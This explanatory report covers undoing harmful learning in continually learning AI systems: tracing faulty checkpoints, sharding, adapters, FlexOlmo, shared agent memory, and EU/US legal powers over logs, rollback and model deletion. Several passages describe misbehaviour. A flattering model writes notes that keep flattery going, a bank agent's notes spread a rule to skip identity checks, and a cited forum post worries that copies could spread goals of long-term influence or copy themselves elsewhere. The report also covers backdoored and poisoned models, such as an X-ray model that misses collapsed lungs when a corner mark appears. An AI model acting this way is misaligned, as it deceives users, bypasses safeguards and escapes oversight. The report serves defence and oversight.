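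Generated data are harder to trace because they contain no weights. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a student model can pick up the bad checkpoint's habits even from answers that look harmless. Saved agent notes can also preserve a fault. If a flattering copy wrote "users prefer answers that begin with praise" in a shared memory, the repaired model may read the note and start flattering people again. The next round of training on its conversations could then put the habit back into the weights.

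A developer can trace these descendants as follows:

1. Use the provenance records to find the first checkpoint that contained the contribution, and stop anyone from using it or its successors for new training.
2. List everything made from those checkpoints, including compressed copies, adapters, merged models, generated data, user feedback on their answers and agent notes.
3. Look up what used each item on the list, add those things too, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
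4. Search for unrecorded descendants by comparing weights and trying the known trigger. Models trained only on the bad checkpoint's answers won't show up in a comparison of weights.
5. Repair parents before their children. Merge or retrain the affected models from clean parts, and set aside the suspect data and notes.
6. Test each repaired model in the form that users receive, once with its saved notes and once without them.

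If the fault appears only when the model can read its notes, the weights are probably not the cause. The developer can then delete notes, one at a time or in groups, until the fault disappears.

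## Can a system be designed so that its learning is easy to undo?

Removing a contribution is difficult mainly because training blends it with the others in the same weights. A developer can avoid much of this by keeping contributions apart from the start, in separate models, detachable modules or written notes.

In the three-copy example, suppose A, B and C each train their own weight, and the system answers with the average. The weights approach 0, 0 and 12, so the answer approaches 4, just as it did in the merged model. If C leaves, the average of the other two is 0, which is correct. A's and B's updates never counteracted C's, because C's updates never reached them.

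### Sharded training

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, turned this idea into a training method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With 20 shards, it works like this:

1. The developer divides the data into 20 equal shards and puts each record in only one of them.
2. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
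3. Within a shard, the program adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, all 20 models vote, or the system averages their predictions.

To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the checkpoint before that record's slice. This is an exact replay on at most a twentieth of the data, and starting from the checkpoint cuts the retraining by about another third on average.

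Random deletions soon use up this advantage. If K randomly chosen records have to go at once and there are S shards, the expected share of the data that needs retraining is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

With 20 shards, that is 5% for one record, 40% for ten, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time saving disappeared once deletions exceeded about three times the number of shards.

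Someone investigating an attack usually wants to delete whole accounts, not random records. If the developer puts all of an account's data in one shard, removing the account affects only that shard, however much data the account sent. But if accounts are assigned to shards at random, an attacker with 50 accounts would still have data in about 18 of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping people who are likely to request deletion, and a developer could also group new or unverified accounts.

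Accuracy suffers because each model is trained on so little data. On two simple tasks, SISA with 20 shards lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast for 8 deletions when the task was classifying shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions when it was reading house numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the correct label appeared among the system's five best guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. Starting every model from the same pretrained network helped a lot. In a test with 100 categories and ten shards, the top guess was correct about four percentage points less often. Using a pretrained network is also closer to how companies build products today, but the shared network can't have been trained on data that might need deleting.

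The evidence still comes mostly from classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, applies the method to convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. A chatbot built this way would have to run 20 language models for every answer, and voting is less useful when each model writes a different paragraph.

Sharding doesn't solve the earlier problem of users reacting to someone else's contribution. If A's users complain that the joint answer of 4 is too high, their complaints stay in A's shard after the developer deletes C's shard. The developer could prevent this by showing each user only the model trained on their own shard, but then users would no longer benefit from the other shards.

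### Detachable adapters and experts

Adapters keep contributions apart using fewer resources, because all contributors can share one frozen base model. Each customer's data trains only that customer's adapter. Detaching the adapter removes everything the model learned from that customer, with no retraining. Comparing the model's answers to the same questions with and without the adapter shows what it changed. This works as long as nobody has merged the adapter into the base weights or trained another adapter on top of it.

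The drawback is that a lesson in one customer's adapter doesn't help other customers. If the developer adds several adapters together to share their lessons, the result is a merge of finished models, and subtracting one works under the conditions described earlier.

FlexOlmo shares lessons without adding the weights together. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it as a mixture of experts, a network in which many layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts. A small component called the router chooses which of them process each token. If x is the token's internal representation, the output of such a layer is

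output = Σᵢ pᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

where Mᵢ is expert i and pᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The sum covers only the experts that the router chose.

Developers normally train all the experts and the router together. In FlexOlmo, each data owner instead copies the expert blocks of the same public model and trains the copy on private data, while the original experts and the rest of the network stay frozen. Because the new experts all learn to work alongside the same public one, they can also work with each other. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the average score of a smaller version fell from 44.4 to 38.8.

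The router is separable too, because it holds one row of numbers per expert. An owner's row starts as an average description of that owner's documents. If an owner opts out, the developer deletes that owner's expert and row.

Shi and colleagues started with a public model of seven billion weights and added seven experts, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Most of these kinds of text were stand-ins for private data. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4, with the largest gain in mathematics (8.2 to 48.5). Removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

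A comparison with four experts gives a rough estimate of how keeping the data separate affects performance. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained jointly on all the same data scored 51.5 with twice as much training computation as FlexOlmo, and 46.3 with the same amount. But FlexOlmo takes more computation to run. The full version uses 20 billion weights for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model.

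The model's best scores came after Shi and colleagues combined the experts and then tuned the whole router on public documents that resembled the private ones. This tuning adjusted the router's rows to the presence of the other experts, so deleting an expert removes its weights completely but leaves small adjustments in the remaining rows. Developers who want an exact removal can skip the tuning or repeat it each time they delete an expert. Skipping it lowered the full model's score by only 1.1 points.

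FlexOlmo can remove only whole experts. To delete one document, its owner has to retrain an expert that learned from 50 billion tokens. Each expert adds over four billion weights, so the design suits a dozen hospitals better than a million phones. Opting out doesn't remove an expert from copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. When Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, it produced a close match for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on that data.

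### Learning in shared notes

A developer can also keep the weights frozen and let the copies write down what they learn. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with Spark, a shared memory system made by their own company. Their agents handled requests from simulated bank customers and had to find the relevant rules in about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent could save a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" and look it up later.

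In one version, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct actions after a failure. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Notes available to the agent | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Its own, from success or failure alone | 10.3% | not tested |
| Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
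| The other model's, from corrections | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The agents faced the same 97 tasks four times, in differently worded conversations, so these results are about situations that recur. The feedback was always correct, which real customers' feedback won't be. Still, the gains were large, and the last row shows that notes written by one model can help another.

Memory doesn't always help as much as it first appears to, though. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) audited their own agent for translating database code. Memory seemed to raise its score by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 72% of the test items had the same reference answer as a training item, and on the other 103 the gain was 0.002, which could easily have been chance. A simple program that copied the answer to the most similar training item beat every version of the agent.

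Their records also show that, at the last checkpoint, one stored example appeared in the agent's instructions for 356 of the 367 test items. A mistake in that example could have affected nearly everything the agent did, although deleting the example would have taken only a moment.

### Testing one note at a time

Written notes make leave-one-out testing affordable. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, applied it to four existing memory systems. They froze each store, split its contents into single claims and ran later tasks with and without each claim:

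effect of a claim = average of (score with the full store − score without the claim)

They repeated every comparison five times, usually over ten later tasks, and called a claim harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero. Between 12% and 33% of the claims were harmful, depending on the system and the type of task. A claim with no effect would fail this test only about 2.5% of the time, so chance explains little of the result. Some claims were out of date, and others depended on information that the agent wouldn't have the next time.

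Testing a note takes about 50 task runs without it, plus the runs with the full store, but no retraining. This is practical for checking a suspicious note, but testing every note in a store of thousands would take many runs. Like leave-one-out retraining, the test can also miss the effect of bad advice that appears in two notes, because removing one leaves the other in place.

Huang and Ma's own system is designed to keep bad claims out in the first place. A claim that the agent has observed directly, such as the name of a database column, goes into use at once. A generalisation goes into use only when the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by three. With this rule, 4–6% of the claims in use were harmful, compared with 16–22% when the system accepted every claim immediately.

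### What a deleted note leaves behind

A note is easy to delete, but it may already have influenced other notes. Suppose one copy of a bank's agent writes, "Customers who are travelling can skip the identity check." A second copy follows this advice, pleases the customer, and writes, "Skipping checks works well for urgent requests." Later the memory system combines several notes into a general rule that speed matters more than verification. If an overseer deletes the first note, the second note and the general rule remain. Neither mentions travel, so a search for similar wording might miss them.

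Spark, an existing system, merges duplicate notes and derives new notes from groups of related ones, including notes that no agent wrote. Tablan and colleagues rightly present this as useful housekeeping, but it also means that one contribution can end up in several places.

To remove a note properly, the overseer needs to know which notes came from it and which agents had read it before writing their own. Huang and Ma record where each claim came from, including any earlier claims it builds on and the episodes that support it. An overseer could use such records to withdraw evidence as well as text. If a general rule has three supporting episodes and one came from an attacker, removing that episode leaves two, which is too few, so the rule goes out of use until new evidence arrives.

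This becomes impractical when nearly every agent has read the bad note, as could have happened with the example that reached 97% of test items. The overseer would then do better to restore a copy of the store from before the note was added, then check later notes before adding them back. Emptying the store entirely would still return the model to exactly the weights that the developer tested before release.

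A shared store can spread values as well as facts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 sequence on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, discusses this risk. If one copy came to want long-term influence, it would have a reason to write notes that gave other copies the same goal. A copy without such a goal would have no particular reason to spread its values, so the most worrying values might spread best.

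In the closest real case in the post, chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts online that other people could use to bring up the same persona. Those personas needed humans to pass them on, while a shared memory would connect the copies directly. The banking experiment makes spread through shared memory more plausible, since it showed that notes can change a different model's behaviour. But those notes contained rules about accounts and cards, so they provide little evidence about how well a goal would spread.

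### How the designs compare

| Design | Capability cost | Tracing a fault | Removing a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jointly trained model | None | Hard; needs attribution or retraining | Hard; needs replay or a rollback |
| Sharded training | Under 2 points on simple tasks, about 19 on ImageNet; every model runs for each answer | Easy down to the shard, by switching shards off | Retrain one shard, or nearly all after many random deletions |
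| One adapter per contributor | Others don't benefit unless adapters are combined | Easy, by detaching the adapter | Detach it; no retraining |
| FlexOlmo | About 4 points below joint training on the same data; more computation per answer | Easy down to the expert, by leaving experts out | Delete the expert and its router row; retune the router if necessary |
| Shared text memory | Disputed; may not suit entirely new subjects | Easiest; read the notes, then test without one | Delete the note, then look for others that depend on it |

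The ease of tracing assumes that one module or note caused the fault. Combinations take more tests, as they do with merged models.

### Text or weights?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues for learning that is both bounded and legible. Bounded learning can move a model only a limited distance from the version that passed its safety tests, which is also the aim of the drift limits discussed earlier. Legible learning is stored in a form that people can read, so they can spot a changed goal and delete the memories behind it. They can also run a filter on what the agent saved, instead of using everything it saw to guess what it learned.

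The post accepts that this is a matter of degree. Researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes, and a store with months of notes would be hard to reproduce in a safety test. Text also adds a risk, because files are much easier to copy than a model's weights. An agent that kept its whole character in a few files could in principle set up new copies of itself elsewhere. The post still considers opaque shared memory the greater danger.

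Notes may also become harder to read over time. The post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It suggests training models to write notes that help them later, with a penalty for length, but warns that this could produce dense notes that people struggle to understand. A developer who relies on reading the notes should therefore test whether people still understand them.

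The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that notes can support open-ended learning. In the discussion under the post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposes a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then gives it linear algebra textbooks to read while it works. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks.

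A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. Byrnes argues that one pass has too few steps to build up all those ideas from unfamiliar text. Studying textbooks for weeks changes a person's brain, but the model's weights stay the same, and its own notes are only more unfamiliar text.

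Another commenter replies that a model can work through an idea over several passes, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. It can write down an explanation that its early layers can use quickly, and training could make it better at writing such explanations. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research would require many entirely new concepts, since existing fields already supply most of them.

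Byrnes answers that even the best explanation is just another textbook. As Byrnes acknowledges, nobody had run the experiment at the time, so both sides were relying on arguments about how these networks work. The experiment would be useful because its result would help show how much capability a developer gives up by keeping the weights frozen.

For many products the question may not matter much. A bank's agent needs to learn which form to use, and Tablan and colleagues showed that it can learn that kind of thing from notes. Byrnes's objection is strongest for systems meant to master or invent whole fields, like the AI Sutskever described.

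Weight changes can also be separable, as adapters and FlexOlmo show. A commenter in the same discussion points to Doc-to-LoRA, a February 2026 method from the company Sakana in which a second network almost instantly produces an adapter from what the system has just experienced. A developer could keep a separate adapter for each document or session and delete it along with its source. This would put some lessons into weights without making them permanent, though Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning.

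Developers may not keep relying on notes for long. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. If it works much better than notes, companies will have a strong commercial reason to use it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses hope that companies won't release models with unbounded updates to the public, and suggests that any developer who updates weights after deployment could repeat some of the model's character training before each new release.

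## Who can demand records, an audit or a rollback?

A developer that has the records an investigator needs may refuse to hand them over. Neither EU law nor US federal law gives anyone a general right to see how a merged model learned, or to make the developer remove one contributor's influence. Several laws give narrower powers, designed to deal with unsafe products, misused personal data or deceptive business practices.

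| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developers, and organisations that use the systems | A reasoned request, a suspected risk or a breach | Authorities can order withdrawal; certifiers can inspect weights as a last resort |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | Missing information, a breach or a suspected systemic risk | Yes, through access to the model and withdrawal |
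| US medical device law | Manufacturers, and hospitals for some reports | A change outside the approved plan, or serious danger | Only indirectly, through a recall of the software |
| EU data protection law | Whoever decides how to use personal data | A person's request, or unlawful use | Sometimes, up to deletion of the model |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | The company named in the order | Unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, deletion of the model |
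| EU product liability law | Manufacturers | An injured person's plausible claim in court | Possibly, as evidence |

### Logs and audits under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its detailed duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. A coding assistant or a phone keyboard doesn't normally fall into either group, so the high-risk rules wouldn't have covered Composer or Gboard.

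These rules don't apply to anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A model that learns every day changes its weights constantly, but it isn't clear whether new weights from the same training program count as a significant change in design. If they don't, a company could release a hiring model in November 2027 and keep retraining it for years without having to follow the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

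Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's copy of the EU AI Act, marked up with the amendments. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The developer must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including information about where the training data came from.

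These logs mostly record what a system did in use. To reconstruct an update, an investigator would need each contribution, the merge weights and every checkpoint, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a developer to save them. Six months is also rather short for a fault that builds up slowly, since it would cover only about the last 880 updates at Composer's fastest pace.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The article also requires measures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Neither rule sets a test or threshold, so much will depend on the unfinished standards.

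National authorities will have full access to the documentation and training data, and to the source code if other checks prove insufficient. For high-risk systems, notified bodies, the organisations that certify products, have an explicit right to examine a trained model and its "relevant parameters", including its weights, once they have exhausted all other reasonable means. The access rules for national authorities don't mention parameters. But an authority can order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and can demand action even if the system complies with the Act.

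The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more direct powers. They have applied in full since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A large language model that learns from its users could fall under these powers, but an annoying habit would be unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

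Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also put the AI Office in charge of many products built on the developer's own general-purpose model. For those products, the Office can order a company to give it access and retain relevant data, and can bring in outside auditors. If the company refuses to submit to an investigation, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. None of these provisions refers to restoring a particular checkpoint, but withdrawing the current version would often have that effect.

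### Changes approved in advance

Frequent learning would be impossible if every update needed a new approval. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer of a learning system planned and documented before the first assessment. The documentation must explain how the system will stay within the rules as it changes, and the instructions must tell users which changes to expect. A certificate for AI in a regulated product can last five years, during which a model updated as often as Composer would change nearly 8,800 times.

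The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, set out how it will retrain, test and release each version, and assess the benefits and risks. It should also state whether updates will be automatic and whether they will be the same at every site. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

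The FDA's 2019 discussion paper gives the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new patient data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and can release the new version if it passes the planned tests. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer can't advertise that under the same plan, because it's a new use that the FDA hasn't reviewed.

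These plans work well for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and measure, which excludes backdoors. An update that reduced false alarms but also ignored every patient whose record contained a certain code would pass the planned tests and look like a permitted change. Under the AI Act, the hidden part would arguably be a substantial modification, because the manufacturer didn't plan it and it breaks the rules, but the duty to seek a new assessment helps little until someone finds the backdoor.

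### Erasing one person's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds whoever decides why and how to use personal data. In federated learning, that could be several hospitals together with the company that runs the server. People can ask these organisations to erase their data, for instance after withdrawing consent, and the organisations normally have a month to respond. They may refuse if they need the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so they may not have to delete evidence of an attack when someone requests erasure.

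Whether the right extends to a trained model depends on whether the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that trained models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain them by querying it, with any means that people are reasonably likely to use. Differential privacy and resistance to membership inference can both help to show this. A keyboard model trained with strong differential privacy is therefore much easier to defend as anonymous than a chatbot that can recite its training text.

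If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to delete the data concerned. If deleting only part of the data isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, as long as that is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Someone who merges another company's fine-tuned model into a product should check whether that company trained it lawfully, because the personal data may still be in the weights.

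The GDPR comes closest of these laws to requiring the removal of a single contribution. But it protects people from misuse of their data, so a poisoned update made from lawfully used scans wouldn't by itself give anyone a right to erasure.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete whole models. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In its 2021 complaint, the FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they agreed, although the feature was on by default for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

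Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with its users' photos and videos, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, the lawyers Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the decision as a sign that regulators would be willing to scrap a model.

The order covered models that Everalbum had built even partly with those images. Under the same rule, if copy C's data in the three-copy example were improper, the developer would have to delete the shared weight, including the contributions from A and B. A developer that had kept C's contribution in a separate adapter could presumably delete only that adapter, which gives companies a practical reason to keep contributions apart.

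The blog Kaizen describes a more recent case involving Match Group, which owns the dating service OkCupid. The AI company Clarifai had received photos and trained face recognition on about three million faces. According to the blog, Clarifai deleted the data and the models under pressure from the FTC. But the FTC's order bound Match, and it isn't clear that any order required Clarifai to delete them.

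The agency may be moving away from this remedy. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deletion of data and algorithms one of the "more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a June 2026 order requiring a company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting 10.1 million students. The deletion requirement applied to stored records, not to anything a model had learned.

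In December 2025 the FTC also cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. According to *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026), the agency considered the case an undue burden on AI innovation. The Rytr order hadn't required the deletion of a model, so its cancellation is only indirect evidence about deletion orders. But Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). The FTC therefore probably won't help an overseer who only suspects that a model has learned something bad.

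### Who is liable for what a model learns?

The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that continual learning undermines rules written for finished products. The AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, single out some models by the computing power used to train them. That is already a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate if the model gains abilities in use. An audit before release describes only the model as it was then. Rules that focus on the company have the same weakness if they cover its conduct during development but not what happens later.

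Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may not know how to detect or prevent it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns, and the software company is somewhere in between. Today, AI labs usually have both the expertise and the control, which makes them the obvious target for regulation.

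Wilf-Townsend is mostly concerned with models that each user changes separately. With merged learning, the developer still chooses the merging rule, tests the result and sends it to everyone, so it keeps much more control than in the insurance example. That control is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for the shared model. It is less clear whether the developer can recover some of the money from a contributor, because that requires evidence of who caused the fault. If the insurance agent's feedback was one of 150 sessions that together taught the model to discriminate, removing that session alone might have changed nothing.

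The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't escape liability merely because the fault came from a later update under its control. It also can't reduce what it owes an injured person because an attacker contributed to the harm.

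The directive also helps people who can't inspect the model. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless it proves otherwise. This gives developers a strong incentive to keep usable records. But the directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, so a company that lost money from a bad update would have to rely on its contract or other law.

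Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, inspection of individual copies, and limits on how developers allow their models to change. Monitoring could intrude on users' privacy, and limits on learning could block useful improvements. For a merged model, inspecting the shared checkpoints would reveal many of the important changes with less intrusion than watching every user, though it wouldn't show who had caused them.

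### One poisoned hospital

Suppose 12 European hospitals train a shared model to read chest X-rays. Each hospital keeps its own scans and sends a monthly weight update to the manufacturer, which merges the updates. One hospital trains in good faith on public images that an attacker has poisoned. The new model passes its tests, but it reports a collapsed lung as healthy whenever a small mark appears in the corner of the scan, and a patient at another hospital is harmed as a result.

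The manufacturer has the clearest duty to notice problems. EU medical device law already requires it to monitor its products and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or ten if a patient dies. EU law only requires countries to encourage hospitals to report incidents, though some countries have stricter rules. If the AI Act covers the model from August 2028, the hospitals will also have to monitor it and, if they suspect a risk, stop using it and warn the manufacturer and the authority. A recital reproduced in the AI Act Explorer lists the risks of systems that keep learning as one reason for monitoring after release.

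None of these duties clearly requires the hospital that sent the bad update to check it before sending it. The AI Act requires a written agreement between a developer and anyone who supplies it with models, components or services, but it doesn't specify whether a monthly weight update counts as any of these. The amendments may also reduce how much of the Act applies, because the Commission can now limit duties that overlap with equivalent medical device rules.

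The national medical device authority can demand documents from the manufacturer and inspect its premises. Under the AI Act it could also demand the system's logs and training data. But the manufacturer doesn't have the scans, and if it used secure aggregation, it never saw the individual updates. The authority would have to ask each hospital for its images, and it can't obtain updates that nobody kept. The hospitals have no general right to examine one another's data or updates. An injured patient could seek evidence through the courts.

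The manufacturer should withdraw the faulty version without waiting for an order. If it doesn't, the medical device authority can make it act or remove the model from the market, and the notified body can suspend its certificate. The amendments leave AI in medical devices to the national authorities, not the AI Office. A data protection authority could step in only if somebody had also misused personal data.

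While investigating the cause, the manufacturer must inform the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect a later investigation. The AI Act has the same rule for other high-risk systems. Continued learning could defeat the purpose of this rule even if nobody deliberately changed the model, which would go through 72 updates in 15 days on Composer's schedule. The manufacturer should therefore stop merging and save the faulty checkpoint, the optimizer state and any updates it holds. It can then roll back immediately to protect patients without destroying evidence.

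In the United States, a hospital would have ten working days to report a death or serious injury linked to the software. It would report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device that could seriously injure or kill people, and can then require a recall. It could also check whether the monthly updates had followed the authorised plan. If an update contained a backdoor but passed all the planned tests, that might show that the plan was inadequate, not that the manufacturer had broken it.

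Both the European and the American authority would require the manufacturer to end the danger, but neither would normally prescribe how to remove the hospital's contribution from the weights. The manufacturer could propose a rollback, a replay or a filter, and the authority would then need evidence that the chosen method had worked. The hospitals could make that evidence much easier to produce by agreeing, before training starts, who will keep the updates and under what conditions someone may unmask them after an incident.
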